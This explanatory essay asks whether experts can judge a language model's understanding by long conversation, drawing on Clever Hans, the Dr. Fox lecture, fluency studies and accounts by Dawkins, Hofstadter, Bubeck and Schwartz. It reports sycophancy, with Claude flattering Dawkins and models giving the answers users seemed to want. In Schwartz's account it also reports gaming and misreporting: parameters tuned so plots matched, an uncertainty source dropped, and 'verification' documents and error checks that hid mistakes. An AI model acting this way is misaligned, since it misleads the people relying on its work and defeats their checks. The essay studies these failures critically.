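# Can domain experts reliably judge a language model's understanding by talking with it at length?

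## What understanding means here, and what makes a judgement of it reliable

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to write a reply to whatever a person types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Scientists, doctors and scholars who want to know whether a model understands their subject often talk with it for a few hours. They choose questions as they go, without an answer key, follow up on whatever interests or worries them, and then judge whether the model understands. Other people have to decide how much to trust that judgement. Usually the same expert has asked the questions and graded the answers, knowing throughout that a machine wrote them.

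In the spring of 2026, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins described conversations with Anthropic's Claude that lasted nearly two days (*If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, Dawkins, 2026). He gave Claude the text of a novel he was writing and found in its comments "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he told it that it must be conscious. Dawkins was about as well placed as anyone to judge comments on his own unfinished novel, but he was the only judge and knew he was talking to a language model.

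His reaction mixes three questions. The first is whether the model's answers are correct. The second is whether it understands the subject, meaning that it can use the field's ideas correctly in new cases and does not merely produce wording that sounds informed. The third is whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be the model. A conscious person may know no chemistry, and Dawkins himself takes seriously the idea of a "competent zombie" that does everything well and feels nothing. An oncologist deciding whether to consult a model about an odd tumour mostly needs to know whether it understands the subject, and "understanding" has the meaning given above in the rest of this report.

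Correct answers occur without understanding more often than one might expect. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote she gave in 2025, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored about as well as people on tests that included them. Mitchell and her collaborator Martha Lewis then set the same puzzles in alphabets with some letters reordered or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and its successors did substantially worse. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. But it shows that a good score can leave open whether the solver has the general idea or only knows familiar instances of it.

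### Why behaviour is disputed evidence

An expert who talks with a model observes only its behaviour, and some philosophers deny that behaviour could ever be enough to show understanding. In the best-known argument, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a perfectly sensible conversation by looking up its replies.

Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers considers every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour, a vast but finite number, and records all those in which one party's contributions make sense throughout. When a questioner types a first sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the questioner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and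 prints the fourth sentence of one of them, continuing this way until the hour ends. The machine can respond sensibly to any question, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies is that of the programmers who wrote them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is his answer to the objection that nobody could build it, which his own estimate supports. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

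That seems a fair answer to a philosopher who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it should trouble a working evaluator less. No real system can hold the full table, so a conversation that moves far enough from familiar topics must reach questions with no stored reply. A real system could still have memorised some of the answers. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that the training text of a large model includes hundreds of thousands of academic publications and the dialogues of hundreds of millions of people, and that networks of this type can memorise a great deal. An expert's favourite hard question may well be in the training text, with its answer. Millière and Buckner think that language models do more than look things up, since they can also blend patterns from their training into new output. But they suggest treating the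 lookup explanation as a null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence rules it out. Researchers who study animal behaviour have worked this way for more than a century.

This is roughly why most evaluators still rely on behaviour. Block concedes that we normally judge intelligence by inputs and outputs, even though doing so can mislead us. The alternative is to inspect the network's internal workings, a field Mitchell describes as still in its infancy. An oncologist cannot do that through a chat window anyway, but can choose cases the model is unlikely to have memorised.

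### Errors in both directions

A judge can decide that a machine understands when it does not (a false positive) or that it does not understand when it does (a false negative), and Block gives an example of each. The false positive involves a short program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. Anyone who typed a sentence containing "father" got one of its stock replies about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary, a lay user, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block adds that the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do, so the judge's purpose mattered as well as the time spent. In the false negative, a judge might miss a machine's understanding because its answers have a mechanical style.

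Reliability is how well judges agree with one another, or with themselves on a second occasion, while validity is whether they are right. Judges can be reliable without being valid if they all make the same mistake. Validity without reliability is hard to achieve, since a judge whose opinion changes from one hour to the next cannot be right both times. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. These were ordinary users, not experts grading a language model, so the exact figure may not apply to such experts. In the same literature, people repeated their extreme ratings more consistently than their middling ones, which suggests that a verdict of "it mostly understands" is less reliable than "brilliant" or "hopeless".

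How strongly a favourable verdict supports the claim that a model understands a field depends on how often the judge approves models that don't understand it and how often the judge rejects models that do. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 models understand the field and 100 do not. A lenient judge approves 90% of the models that understand and 60% of those that do not. That gives 90 correct approvals and 60 mistaken ones, so an approved model has a 60% chance of understanding the field. A stricter judge approves 80% of the models that understand and 10% of those that do not. That gives 80 correct approvals and 10 mistaken ones, so the chance is 89%. The stricter judge misses more of the models that understand, but this judge's approval is much stronger evidence of understanding.

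What matters is the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.5 for the lenient judge and 8 for the strict one. The rule for updating is to multiply the starting odds by that ratio:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (rate of "yes" when true ÷ rate of "yes" when false)

A "no" from the lenient judge lowers a 50% probability to 20%, almost as far as a "no" from the strict judge (18%). Approvals from five lenient judges would together count for nearly as much as one from the strict judge, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5 and all five multiply them by about 7.6. But this holds only if the judges' mistakes are independent. If the same polished prose misled all five, the fifth approval adds very little to the first. The same condition applies to extra hours of conversation. Dawkins holds that longer and more searching questioning should produce stronger conviction. It should if the additional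 questions make a false positive less likely, but not if they only produce more of whatever misled the judge in the first hour.

### How a conversation misleads its judge

Four features of a conversation can raise the rate of false positives. The first is fluency, meaning how well organised and easy to read an answer is, whether or not it is correct. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe what is easy to take in, and Elangovan and colleagues warn that evaluators of language models let a good general impression influence their judgement of accuracy. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 had assessed factual correctness and completeness with rating scales that record the rater's perception.

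The next two are flattery and agreement, which researchers often group as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or side with their views at the expense of accuracy. Praise for a clever question may make the questioner more forgiving. If the model endorses a contested theory that an expert holds, the expert is likely to take the endorsement for insight, even though the model may have picked up the expert's leanings from the wording of the question.

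Leading, the last of the four, means supplying part of the answer in the question, so that the model gets credit for what the questioner knew. In an example of Block's, a man plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and passes each one's moves to the other. He seems to play brilliant chess. Block says that a performance misleads us about the performer's own intelligence to the degree that it echoes someone else's. The chess player knows what he is doing, but in an interview the echo can arise without anyone intending it, as an investigation in Berlin established in 1904.

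### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching a horse called Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof. He appeared to add, read, spell, tell the date and name musical notes, even for strangers when von Osten was away. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) includes documents from the affair and reports Pfungst's own experiments.

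In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo, a physiologist of the senses and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse in two sessions of more than four hours each. Different members watched different parts of von Osten's body. They found no signal, and unanimously ruled out tricks and unintentional signs of any familiar kind. They took no position on whether Hans could think, and recommended further investigation. Mitchell and others have since written, incorrectly, that the experts declared the horse's abilities genuine. The experts had been looking mainly for cheating, but much of the public took the absence of cheating as proof that Hans could think.

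Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the experiments that followed in October and November. He mainly compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that no one could blame the failures on Hans being tired or sulking.

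| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Find a named word in a row of placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Tests with large blinders showed that the help was visual. Hans was right in 6% of 35 trials when he could not see the questioner and in 89% of 56 when he could. Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten closely. Hans began to tap when the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof. At the right number the questioner's head jerked up, seldom by as much as a millimetre, and Hans stopped. When Pfungst asked for 13 and deliberately stayed bent forward until 20, Hans tapped 20. The horse's apparent character also came from the questioner. If the jerk came slightly late, Hans stopped his hoof in mid-air,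 and onlookers thought he had caught his own mistake.

Gaps in the precautions let Hans pick up cues from people who knew the answers. In a spelling test, Pfungst knew the positions of only two letters on the chart, and Hans got only those two right. Hans named the weekday correctly for 4 dates out of 14, and his keeper, who was standing by, turned out to know those four. With smaller blinders Hans could sometimes see round the edge, and a general had already told a newspaper that the horse answered perfectly well with one eye covered.

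People who test language models use a related precaution called blinding, in which the judge is not told which person or system produced an answer. Pfungst hid the answer from the questioner instead. Both measures keep the judge's knowledge and expectations from influencing the result. Pfungst's trials show that a precaution that only partly works can be worse than none, because it creates false confidence.

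In a typed conversation, an expert's wording can cue a model much as the questioner's head movements cued Hans. The expert may put the key technical term into the question, or write "are you sure?" after a wrong answer and move on after a right one, which signals to the model when to stop. The comparison is limited because Hans knew no arithmetic, whereas a model can answer many questions that the person asking cannot. Evaluators also have an advantage over the Berlin commission because the cues stay in the transcript, where someone else can look for them.

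The person giving the cues is unlikely to notice them. Pfungst later took the horse's part in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people who did not know the purpose of the experiment each concentrated on a number. All but two made the telltale movement, and hardly any knew they had moved. Knowing about the cues did not always help people see them either. Stumpf writes in his introduction to the book that spectators who had learned what kind of movement to look for kept returning to von Osten's courtyard, watched carefully, and rejected the explanation.

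## Scholars who judged a model by talking with it

Most of the evidence about experts' long conversations with language models comes from the experts' own accounts. Like a doctor's report on a single patient, such an account can show that something happens, for instance that a specialist can overlook a serious error, but not how often. All the judges below knew they were dealing with a machine, and most both asked the questions and graded the answers.

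### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender put absurd questions to GPT-3. Hofstadter published nine of the exchanges in *The Economist*, under the title *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. GPT-3 answered that the world record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 showed no sign of recognizing that it had no idea what it was talking about. He thought most people missed this because they asked questions whose answers were in public text. He did not say how many questions he had tried, or how many GPT-3 had handled well.

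In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) suspected that the way Hofstadter set up the conversation was partly at fault. He gave GPT-3 two of the same questions after a short introduction describing it as a highly intelligent question-answering bot, and got similar answers. He then added an instruction to reply "Nonsense" to questions that were nonsense, and it did so for both. When he also asked for reasons, GPT-3 answered that angels cannot fit on a pin because they do not occupy space. But it also rejected "How tall is an ant?", giving the reason that ants vary in size.

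Readers of the blog post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* had similar trouble. In one reader's test, GPT-3 labeled a question about who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were as nonsense, though another reader got better answers by changing the settings. A third comment explains why the added instruction matters. Suppose GPT-3 initially gives a question a 1 in 10,000 probability of being nonsense, because such questions are rare in ordinary text, and the instruction raises this to 1 in 3. Reaching 80% then takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 8, compared with about 40,000 without the instruction. Crude clues, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, might be enough with the instruction but not without it.

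Hofstadter's version of the test seems closer to what a working scientist needs, because an expert who asks about a nonexistent effect will not warn the model first. But his verdict soon became outdated. According to the same discussion, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, got his examples right without any hint.

The dispute was partly about which answers should count for more. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls an email exchange in which GPT-3's blunders impressed Hofstadter and three others more, while its abilities impressed Aaronson and the writer Scott Alexander more. Longer transcripts would not have settled this, since they would have contained more blunders and more evidence of ability.

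Sejnowski offered another explanation for such disagreements after comparing three interviews. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, had concluded that Google's model LaMDA grasped social concepts. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had concluded that LaMDA was sentient, and Hofstadter had concluded that GPT-3 was clueless. Sejnowski suggested that each model might have mirrored its interviewer. Lemoine had clearly led LaMDA by saying he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asking whether that was true. But three interviews with two models, on three different questions, are weak evidence for a general hypothesis. Sejnowski proposed testing it by having raters score the intelligence of the interviewer and of the model, to see whether the scores rise together. Even if they did, the result would be ambiguous, since better questions may bring out more of what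 a model can do.

By mid-2023 Hofstadter sounded quite different. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI risk* (2023), he said that with models like GPT-4 "it feels like there is something more there", and that machines might soon be far more intelligent than people. He gave general reasons, citing computers' victories at chess and Go, the improvement in translation, and programs that answered difficult questions and even wrote poetry. He was also surprised that a network whose signals run in only one direction could produce deep thinking. He had been alarmed even before his *Economist* article. In the discussion of the same interview, a reader quotes Melanie Mitchell's account of a 2014 meeting at which Hofstadter told a roomful of Google engineers that he was terrified.

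Later Hofstadter sounded sceptical again. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, the scientist Gary Marcus published Hofstadter's reply to a reader who believed a chatbot was showing signs of consciousness. Hofstadter had received dozens of such emails and found the machine-written passages in them empty. "The glibness is the giveaway", he wrote, and he warned that the "Eliza effect", named after Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, has a powerful hold on intelligent people.

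These verdicts may not contradict one another. In 2022 Hofstadter was testing GPT-3's grasp of absurd questions, in 2023 he was reacting to the range of GPT-4's abilities, and in the letter he was judging text about consciousness that other people had prompted a chatbot to write. Because the model, the question and his role all changed, outsiders can't tell how much his standards changed.

### "Sparks" and the defence of free probing

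The best-known defence of judging a model by free exploration came from Sébastien Bubeck, who led a machine learning group at Microsoft Research and had access to GPT-4 for months before its release. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, describes their extensive exploration of an early version of the model and concludes that it showed the first signs of general intelligence. Bubeck explained the method in an interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023).

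Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues had been testing GPT-4 with mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, but he kept wondering whether the answers were somewhere on the internet. One night he asked it to draw a unicorn, his young daughter's favourite animal, in TikZ, a language that describes pictures in code. He was fairly sure nobody had ever put a TikZ unicorn online. The result was crude but had a horn, a tail and legs, and it persuaded him that the model "really understood something". He said further experiments confirmed that it had not copied the drawing.

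Bubeck preferred talking with the model to using benchmarks, the usual fixed sets of questions with an answer key, for several reasons. A model may have been trained on the questions. Google had placed a hidden code in one large collection so that people could detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Exams written for people also don't test abilities that every person has, such as remembering things from one day to the next. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon with a top score, but Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Other tasks have no single right answer, so a model's film review that differs from the one in the answer key may be worse or better. Bubeck thought that GPT-4's ability to explain and discuss its answers distinguished it from a search engine.

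This is a reasonable case for including conversation in an evaluation. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) takes a similar but more cautious view and treats interactive tests as probabilistic evidence that complements benchmarks. But *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points out that a correct answer to a benchmark question does not reveal how the model arrived at it. A good reply in a chat window does not reveal this either.

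The unicorn is persuasive only if nothing like it was in the training data, and outsiders could not check that. Marcus, in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the data, so readers had to accept the central claim without being able to verify it. He added that, according to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, OpenAI had begun to train its models on users' experiments. If so, a hard question may enter the training data after an expert asks it, and would then no longer be new to later models.

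Others objected to the style of evidence. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University complained that companies were using the research paper format for publicity, and noted that the authors called their own approach subjective and informal (PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s ‘General Artificial Intelligence’ Claims Spark Debate*). Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, found the phenomena interesting but the claims "really over-the-top" (Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023)).

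Sap also helped to test one of the claims. Bubeck had said that he could not distinguish GPT-4 from an adult in its grasp of what other people think, and described the thoughtful advice it gave him after an argument with his wife. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, gave 15 models, including GPT-4, six sets of questions about what characters in short stories know, believe or feel. They graded the answers against a key and did not converse with the models. The best scores were nearly perfect on some sets. On stories about social blunders, however, the best model scored lower than it would have by always giving the most common answer, and small changes to familiar puzzles lowered the scores. These models are old now, but the results show that an impression formed in conversation can be much more favourable than the results of a systematic test.

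Free probing also exposed real weaknesses. When Bubeck asked GPT-4 which digit to change in a sum to get a different total, it guessed wrong and then kept making errors to justify the first one. He did not think conversation would be enough to explain such a system either, and compared studying GPT-4 to staring at a waterfall to understand water. When asked what would be an unambiguous demonstration, he named a proof of a theorem that people did not know how to prove, and went on to imagine a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Checking such a proof would not depend on anyone's impression of the model from conversation.

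### A novelist and a physicist

Two scholars described long encounters with Claude in 2026, one in March and the other in May. Dawkins discussed his unpublished novel and much else with it. Schwartz supervised it through a research calculation, described in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026).

| | Dawkins | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise | Author of the novel; evolutionary biologist | Harvard professor specialising in quantum field theory |
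| Length | Nearly two days | Two weeks and more than 110 drafts |
| What he asked for | Poems, comments on the novel, reflections on Claude's existence | A technical paper, with derivations, simulations and plots |
| How he could detect errors | His knowledge of his own book | Recalculation, standard checks in the field, comparison with other models |
| Verdict | Subtle understanding, and consciousness | The level of a second-year graduate student, with expert checking essential |

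Dawkins began by asking Claude for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a challenge he took from Alan Turing, the computing pioneer who proposed judging a machine by conversation. Claude wrote one within seconds, followed by versions in Gaelic and in the styles of several poets. After the novel, they discussed Claude's own nature, which raises the separate problem of whether a model's reports about itself have any value as evidence.

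Claude praised Dawkins throughout the exchange. When he asked whether it experienced "before" earlier than "after", it called this possibly "the most precisely formulated question anyone has ever asked" about its existence. It called his joke about Claudes comparing their humans "absolutely delightful". It said his suggestion that consciousness might emerge in stages "reframes everything we've been discussing today" and that his prediction about the future felt right. The transcript doesn't show how much this praise affected his judgement, though experiments have since measured the effects of flattery on other people.

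Dawkins also improved the evidence himself by giving one of Claude's remarks a generous interpretation that made it seem very human. During a sleepless night, he returned to the conversation and explained that he had restless legs, and Claude replied that it was glad. A blog post, *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?*, reproduces what followed. Claude called its remark a revealing slip. Dawkins disagreed and said it suggested that Claude valued his friendship and missed him. He then corrected himself about Claude missing him and called the remark the most human thing Claude had said.

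Steven Novella, a neurologist and blogger, argued in *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026) that Dawkins had looked for confirmation and never seriously tried to make Claude fail. Novella thought deep philosophical questions were easy for a chatbot because the internet is full of profound-sounding replies to them, and that technical and specific questions reveal more. This is a fair criticism of the questions Dawkins chose. To show how fragile these systems are, Novella asked ChatGPT whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it recommended walking or driving depending on how he worded the question. He concluded from this example that Claude does not think at all, but two answers from a different chatbot are weak evidence for that.

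The novel was a better test than most critics allowed. Because it was unpublished, Claude could not have memorised reviews of it, and its author was well placed to notice a misreading. But he could also easily read too much into a comment, since a general remark about grief or ambition may seem very acute to someone who has particular scenes in mind. Mishra (2026) similarly argues in *Look What You Made Me Do* that expertise can make a judge easier to mislead, because a model trained on the work of literary critics routinely produces the cues that literary people take as signs of another mind.

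In a second essay, *When Claudia met Claudius*, Dawkins (2026) introduced two Claude conversations to each other by letter and described himself as a "passive postman". Futurism's *Claude of the Gaps* replied that he had set up the exchange himself, and that the models still flattered him in their letters to each other. The letters are therefore a weak independent check on his first verdict.

Schwartz had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check the work. It concerned the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons, specifically a point at which the usual approximations break down. Under his rules, he could give Claude Opus 4.5 only text prompts, and could not edit files or paste in his own calculations. This limited how much of the physics he could supply, although his prompts still told the model where to look. When he asked for the entire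 paper in a single prompt, every leading model failed.

After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft that looked professional, with equations that seemed right and plots that matched expectations. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for mistakes. In a graph of the result's uncertainty, it had dropped one source of uncertainty that it considered too large, then smoothed the curve. It had also written "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. At one point he asked it to double-check for errors and it found none, although many remained.

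The worst error was in the factorization formula at the start of the calculation, on which everything else depended. Such a formula splits a hard calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Claude had copied this one from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz, one of the best-qualified judges in the world, missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he spent hours confirming that it was the problem. If understanding means using a field's ideas correctly in new cases, Claude clearly failed to understand here. But it corrected the formula after a short instruction to derive the faulty part from first principles.

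When Schwartz pushed Claude to think hard about something, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify it. He had more success checking results against something outside the conversation, such as by testing whether they reduced to known results in simpler cases. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms.

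The corrected paper contributes a new factorization theorem and predictions that experiments can test, and Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. But the early plots looked much like the correct final one, so the first draft's appearance was weak evidence that it was right.

Andrew Strominger, another Harvard theorist, changed his mind about these models after one solved a problem he was stuck on. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* reports that early versions of ChatGPT had not impressed him, because their clever-sounding answers did not stand up to scrutiny. Then Alex Lupsasca, a former student who had joined OpenAI, invited him to bring a hard problem. Strominger chose a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. He and his collaborators understood the conjecture well enough to state it clearly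 but had failed to prove it, and neither he nor Lupsasca expected a breakthrough.

ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent a week breaking down the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up. Strominger recalled a moment when he felt he was working with a creative person, and added, "that's all psychological". The proof would stand even if that feeling were mistaken.

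### What is missing from these accounts

Dawkins had nothing to compare Claude's comments with. He could have given the same chapters to a weaker model or a human reader and seen whether their comments also struck him as subtle. Strominger had a rough comparison, because an earlier ChatGPT had "just fumbled" when his group tried it on the same problem the previous spring. Sejnowski created a comparison by changing one sentence in the prompt. Both men knew which version they were judging, but they also knew that something other than their own mood had changed.

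Long before his 2023 interview, Hofstadter asked an audience at the Eastman School of Music which of two piano pieces was by Chopin and which was by a computer program. Many of the composition and theory faculty chose wrongly, and one listener thought the computer's piece was "clearly the genuine Chopin". The discussion of the interview quotes this story from Mitchell's book. If Hofstadter had named the composers first, that listener would probably have heard the differences in the real Chopin's favor.

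Few people would publish an essay about a dull half-hour with a chatbot, so without a study that sought such people out, readers would hear mostly from enthusiasts and scoffers. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments for 30 to 60 minutes each. Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a philosophical topic of their choice. None of the 21 was convinced that the models available then could reliably help with serious critical thinking, and individual philosophers called them "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". The philosophers were judging usefulness, and the models are now old, so their judgments do not refute Dawkins.

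The firms that make or sell the models also influence which accounts get published. Anthropic published Schwartz's account, Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its search engine when Bubeck praised the model, and an OpenAI vice president co-authored Strominger's paper. These ties don't make the physics wrong, but a physicist who had only a hopeless draft after two weeks would have had a harder time finding a publisher.

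### Whether longer questioning should convince more

Dawkins applied his principle about longer and more searching questioning to consciousness, but it is at least as plausible for understanding. Each new question gives the model another chance to fail. An expert can ask for the reason behind an answer, change one condition of the problem, or return to the question an hour later to see whether the model contradicts itself. A fixed exam can't follow up on answers this way, because its author writes all the questions before seeing any answers.

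A long conversation could provide much stronger evidence than a single answer, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model that lacks understanding fails each searching question 10% of the time, and one that has it fails 1% of the time. After one correct answer, the odds that the model understands rise by a factor of 1.1. After 30 straight correct answers, they rise by a factor of about 17, because the first model has a 4% chance of such a run and the second has a 74% chance.

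The calculation assumes that the expert notices every failure. If the expert misses half of them, the factor for 30 apparently correct answers drops from 17 to about 4. If the expert notices none, or asks only questions on which both models would do equally well, the factor stays at 1 however long the conversation lasts. Schwartz's wrong formula shows that missed failures are a practical worry even for a specialist, and Novella essentially complained that Dawkins had asked questions on which both models would do equally well.

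It also assumes that the answers are independent, but in a single conversation each of the model's replies depends on everything already in the transcript. Bubeck saw GPT-4 support an early mistake with further mistakes, and a commenter on Hofstadter's questions suggested that once GPT-3 had given one absurd answer, the others were likely to follow. This dependence can also work in a model's favour. By the second day, the transcript contains much about what the expert believes and enjoys, and the model can use this to produce replies that the expert will like.

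A longer conversation seems to help mainly when the expert uses the time for checks that could change their judgment. Schwartz would have thought much better of the draft if he had stopped on the third day. The extra time was useful because he recalculated the results, and as he did, his opinion fell and then recovered. If he had used those days to ask Claude whether it was sure, he might have become more confident in a wrong paper.

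Long conversations also make that kind of testing socially harder. The philosophers whom Ye and colleagues interviewed said that a good discussion partner is charitable and trusting, which is sensible advice for doing philosophy but not for examining a model. Bubeck remarked that people develop a kind of relationship with the system. Dawkins said he felt uncomfortable about trying Claude's patience with too many questions, and that when he suspected it might not be conscious, he kept this to himself for fear of hurting its feelings.

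## Experiments on fluent wording and expert judgement

In *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), the medical education researchers Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested whether good delivery could win over professionals when a lecture had no content. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him speak on game theory in the education of physicians, about which he knew nothing. They coached him to fill an hour with double talk, invented words, contradictions and jokes, and then to answer questions the same way for half an hour.

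Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers heard Fox in person. Another eleven people from the same professions watched a recording, as did 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course. All three groups gave mostly favourable answers on a short yes-or-no questionnaire. Most said that Fox had stimulated their thinking, and one claimed to have read his publications. Even the half-hour of questions, the part most like an expert's interview with a language model, did not expose him.

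This famous experiment has three weaknesses. Nobody heard a real lecture on the same subject, so Naftulin and his colleagues could not tell whether the audience would have liked one any better. They did not test what the listeners had learned. The listeners were also professionals in psychiatry or teaching, not experts in game theory, the subject of the lecture. Ware and Reed Williams included a comparison in *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1975) by filming lively and flat versions of lectures that made many, some or few substantive points. The amount of content affected students' ratings much less when the delivery was lively than when it was flat.

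In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to several groups of students. They tested whether students rated the lecture well because people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests, because they knew too little about the topic, or because the grand introduction had swayed them. The lecture pleased students throughout these tests. But when asked directly about learning, the students who had enjoyed it did not believe that they had learned from it. Enjoying a lecture therefore doesn't necessarily mean being fooled by it. Similarly, an expert who calls a conversation with a model stimulating might be less positive if asked which of the model's claims they would now rely on.

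### Why easy text seems true

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which people take in information. On the usual account, readers notice that a sentence feels easy but not why, and if they are judging whether it is true, that feeling makes them more likely to believe it. This is usually sensible, because familiar statements are easy to take in, and statements that people meet often are usually true. But the ease can also come from something with no bearing on truth, such as the colour of the ink.

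In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed volunteers statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. The volunteers judged the easily read statements true slightly more often. The effect was small, and the statements were ones that most people would have to guess at.

Readers also give the author credit when a text is easy to read. Daniel Oppenheimer, in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), replaced simple words in application essays with longer synonyms, and the Stanford students who read them thought the authors less intelligent. When the text was hard to read because the printing was obviously faint, readers did not hold it against the author, and if anything overcorrected. They could discount the difficulty because they could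 see its cause, but someone reading a well-written answer on a screen sees no such outside cause for its ease.

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues had students read a set of statements and later rate how true these and some new ones were. Repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and it raised the ratings even of falsehoods that contradicted what the students knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Fazio and colleagues suggest that people often rely on how easy a statement feels to take in, and search their memory only when it feels difficult. If so, a judge can know the fact that would expose an error and still not use it.

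These experiments used short texts and lay judges, so they give little evidence of how large the effect would be for a specialist reading several pages on their own subject. The effect could also take a different form for specialists, because they read their field's technical vocabulary, which slows down outsiders, as easily as plain words. An answer full of jargon may therefore feel especially fluent to the specialist judging it.

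### Confident wording, and training that rewards it

The effect of tone is easy to test because language models can produce the same kind of answer in almost any tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in single outputs, without conversing with the models. To estimate the true number of errors, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

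The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. They thought hesitant text contained more factual errors than ordinary output, but the researchers' own check found fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. An expert who expects mastery to sound confident could likewise wrongly reject a model because of its cautious tone.

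Another part of the study shows that an overall impression can affect particular judgements. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed the crowdworkers an output that the model had written for a different request. Such an output was irrelevant to the request on the screen but no less factual, and the instructions told the crowdworkers to judge facts in absolute terms. They still marked it down for factual errors. When a separate group gave each output a single score for quality, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

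Nobody in this experiment was a domain expert. The researchers put "expert" in quotation marks when they described their own checks, and admitted that those checks were not strictly unbiased. Their judgement differed from the crowdworkers' mostly in the care they took, so the comparison may show the value of careful checking more than the value of knowledge.

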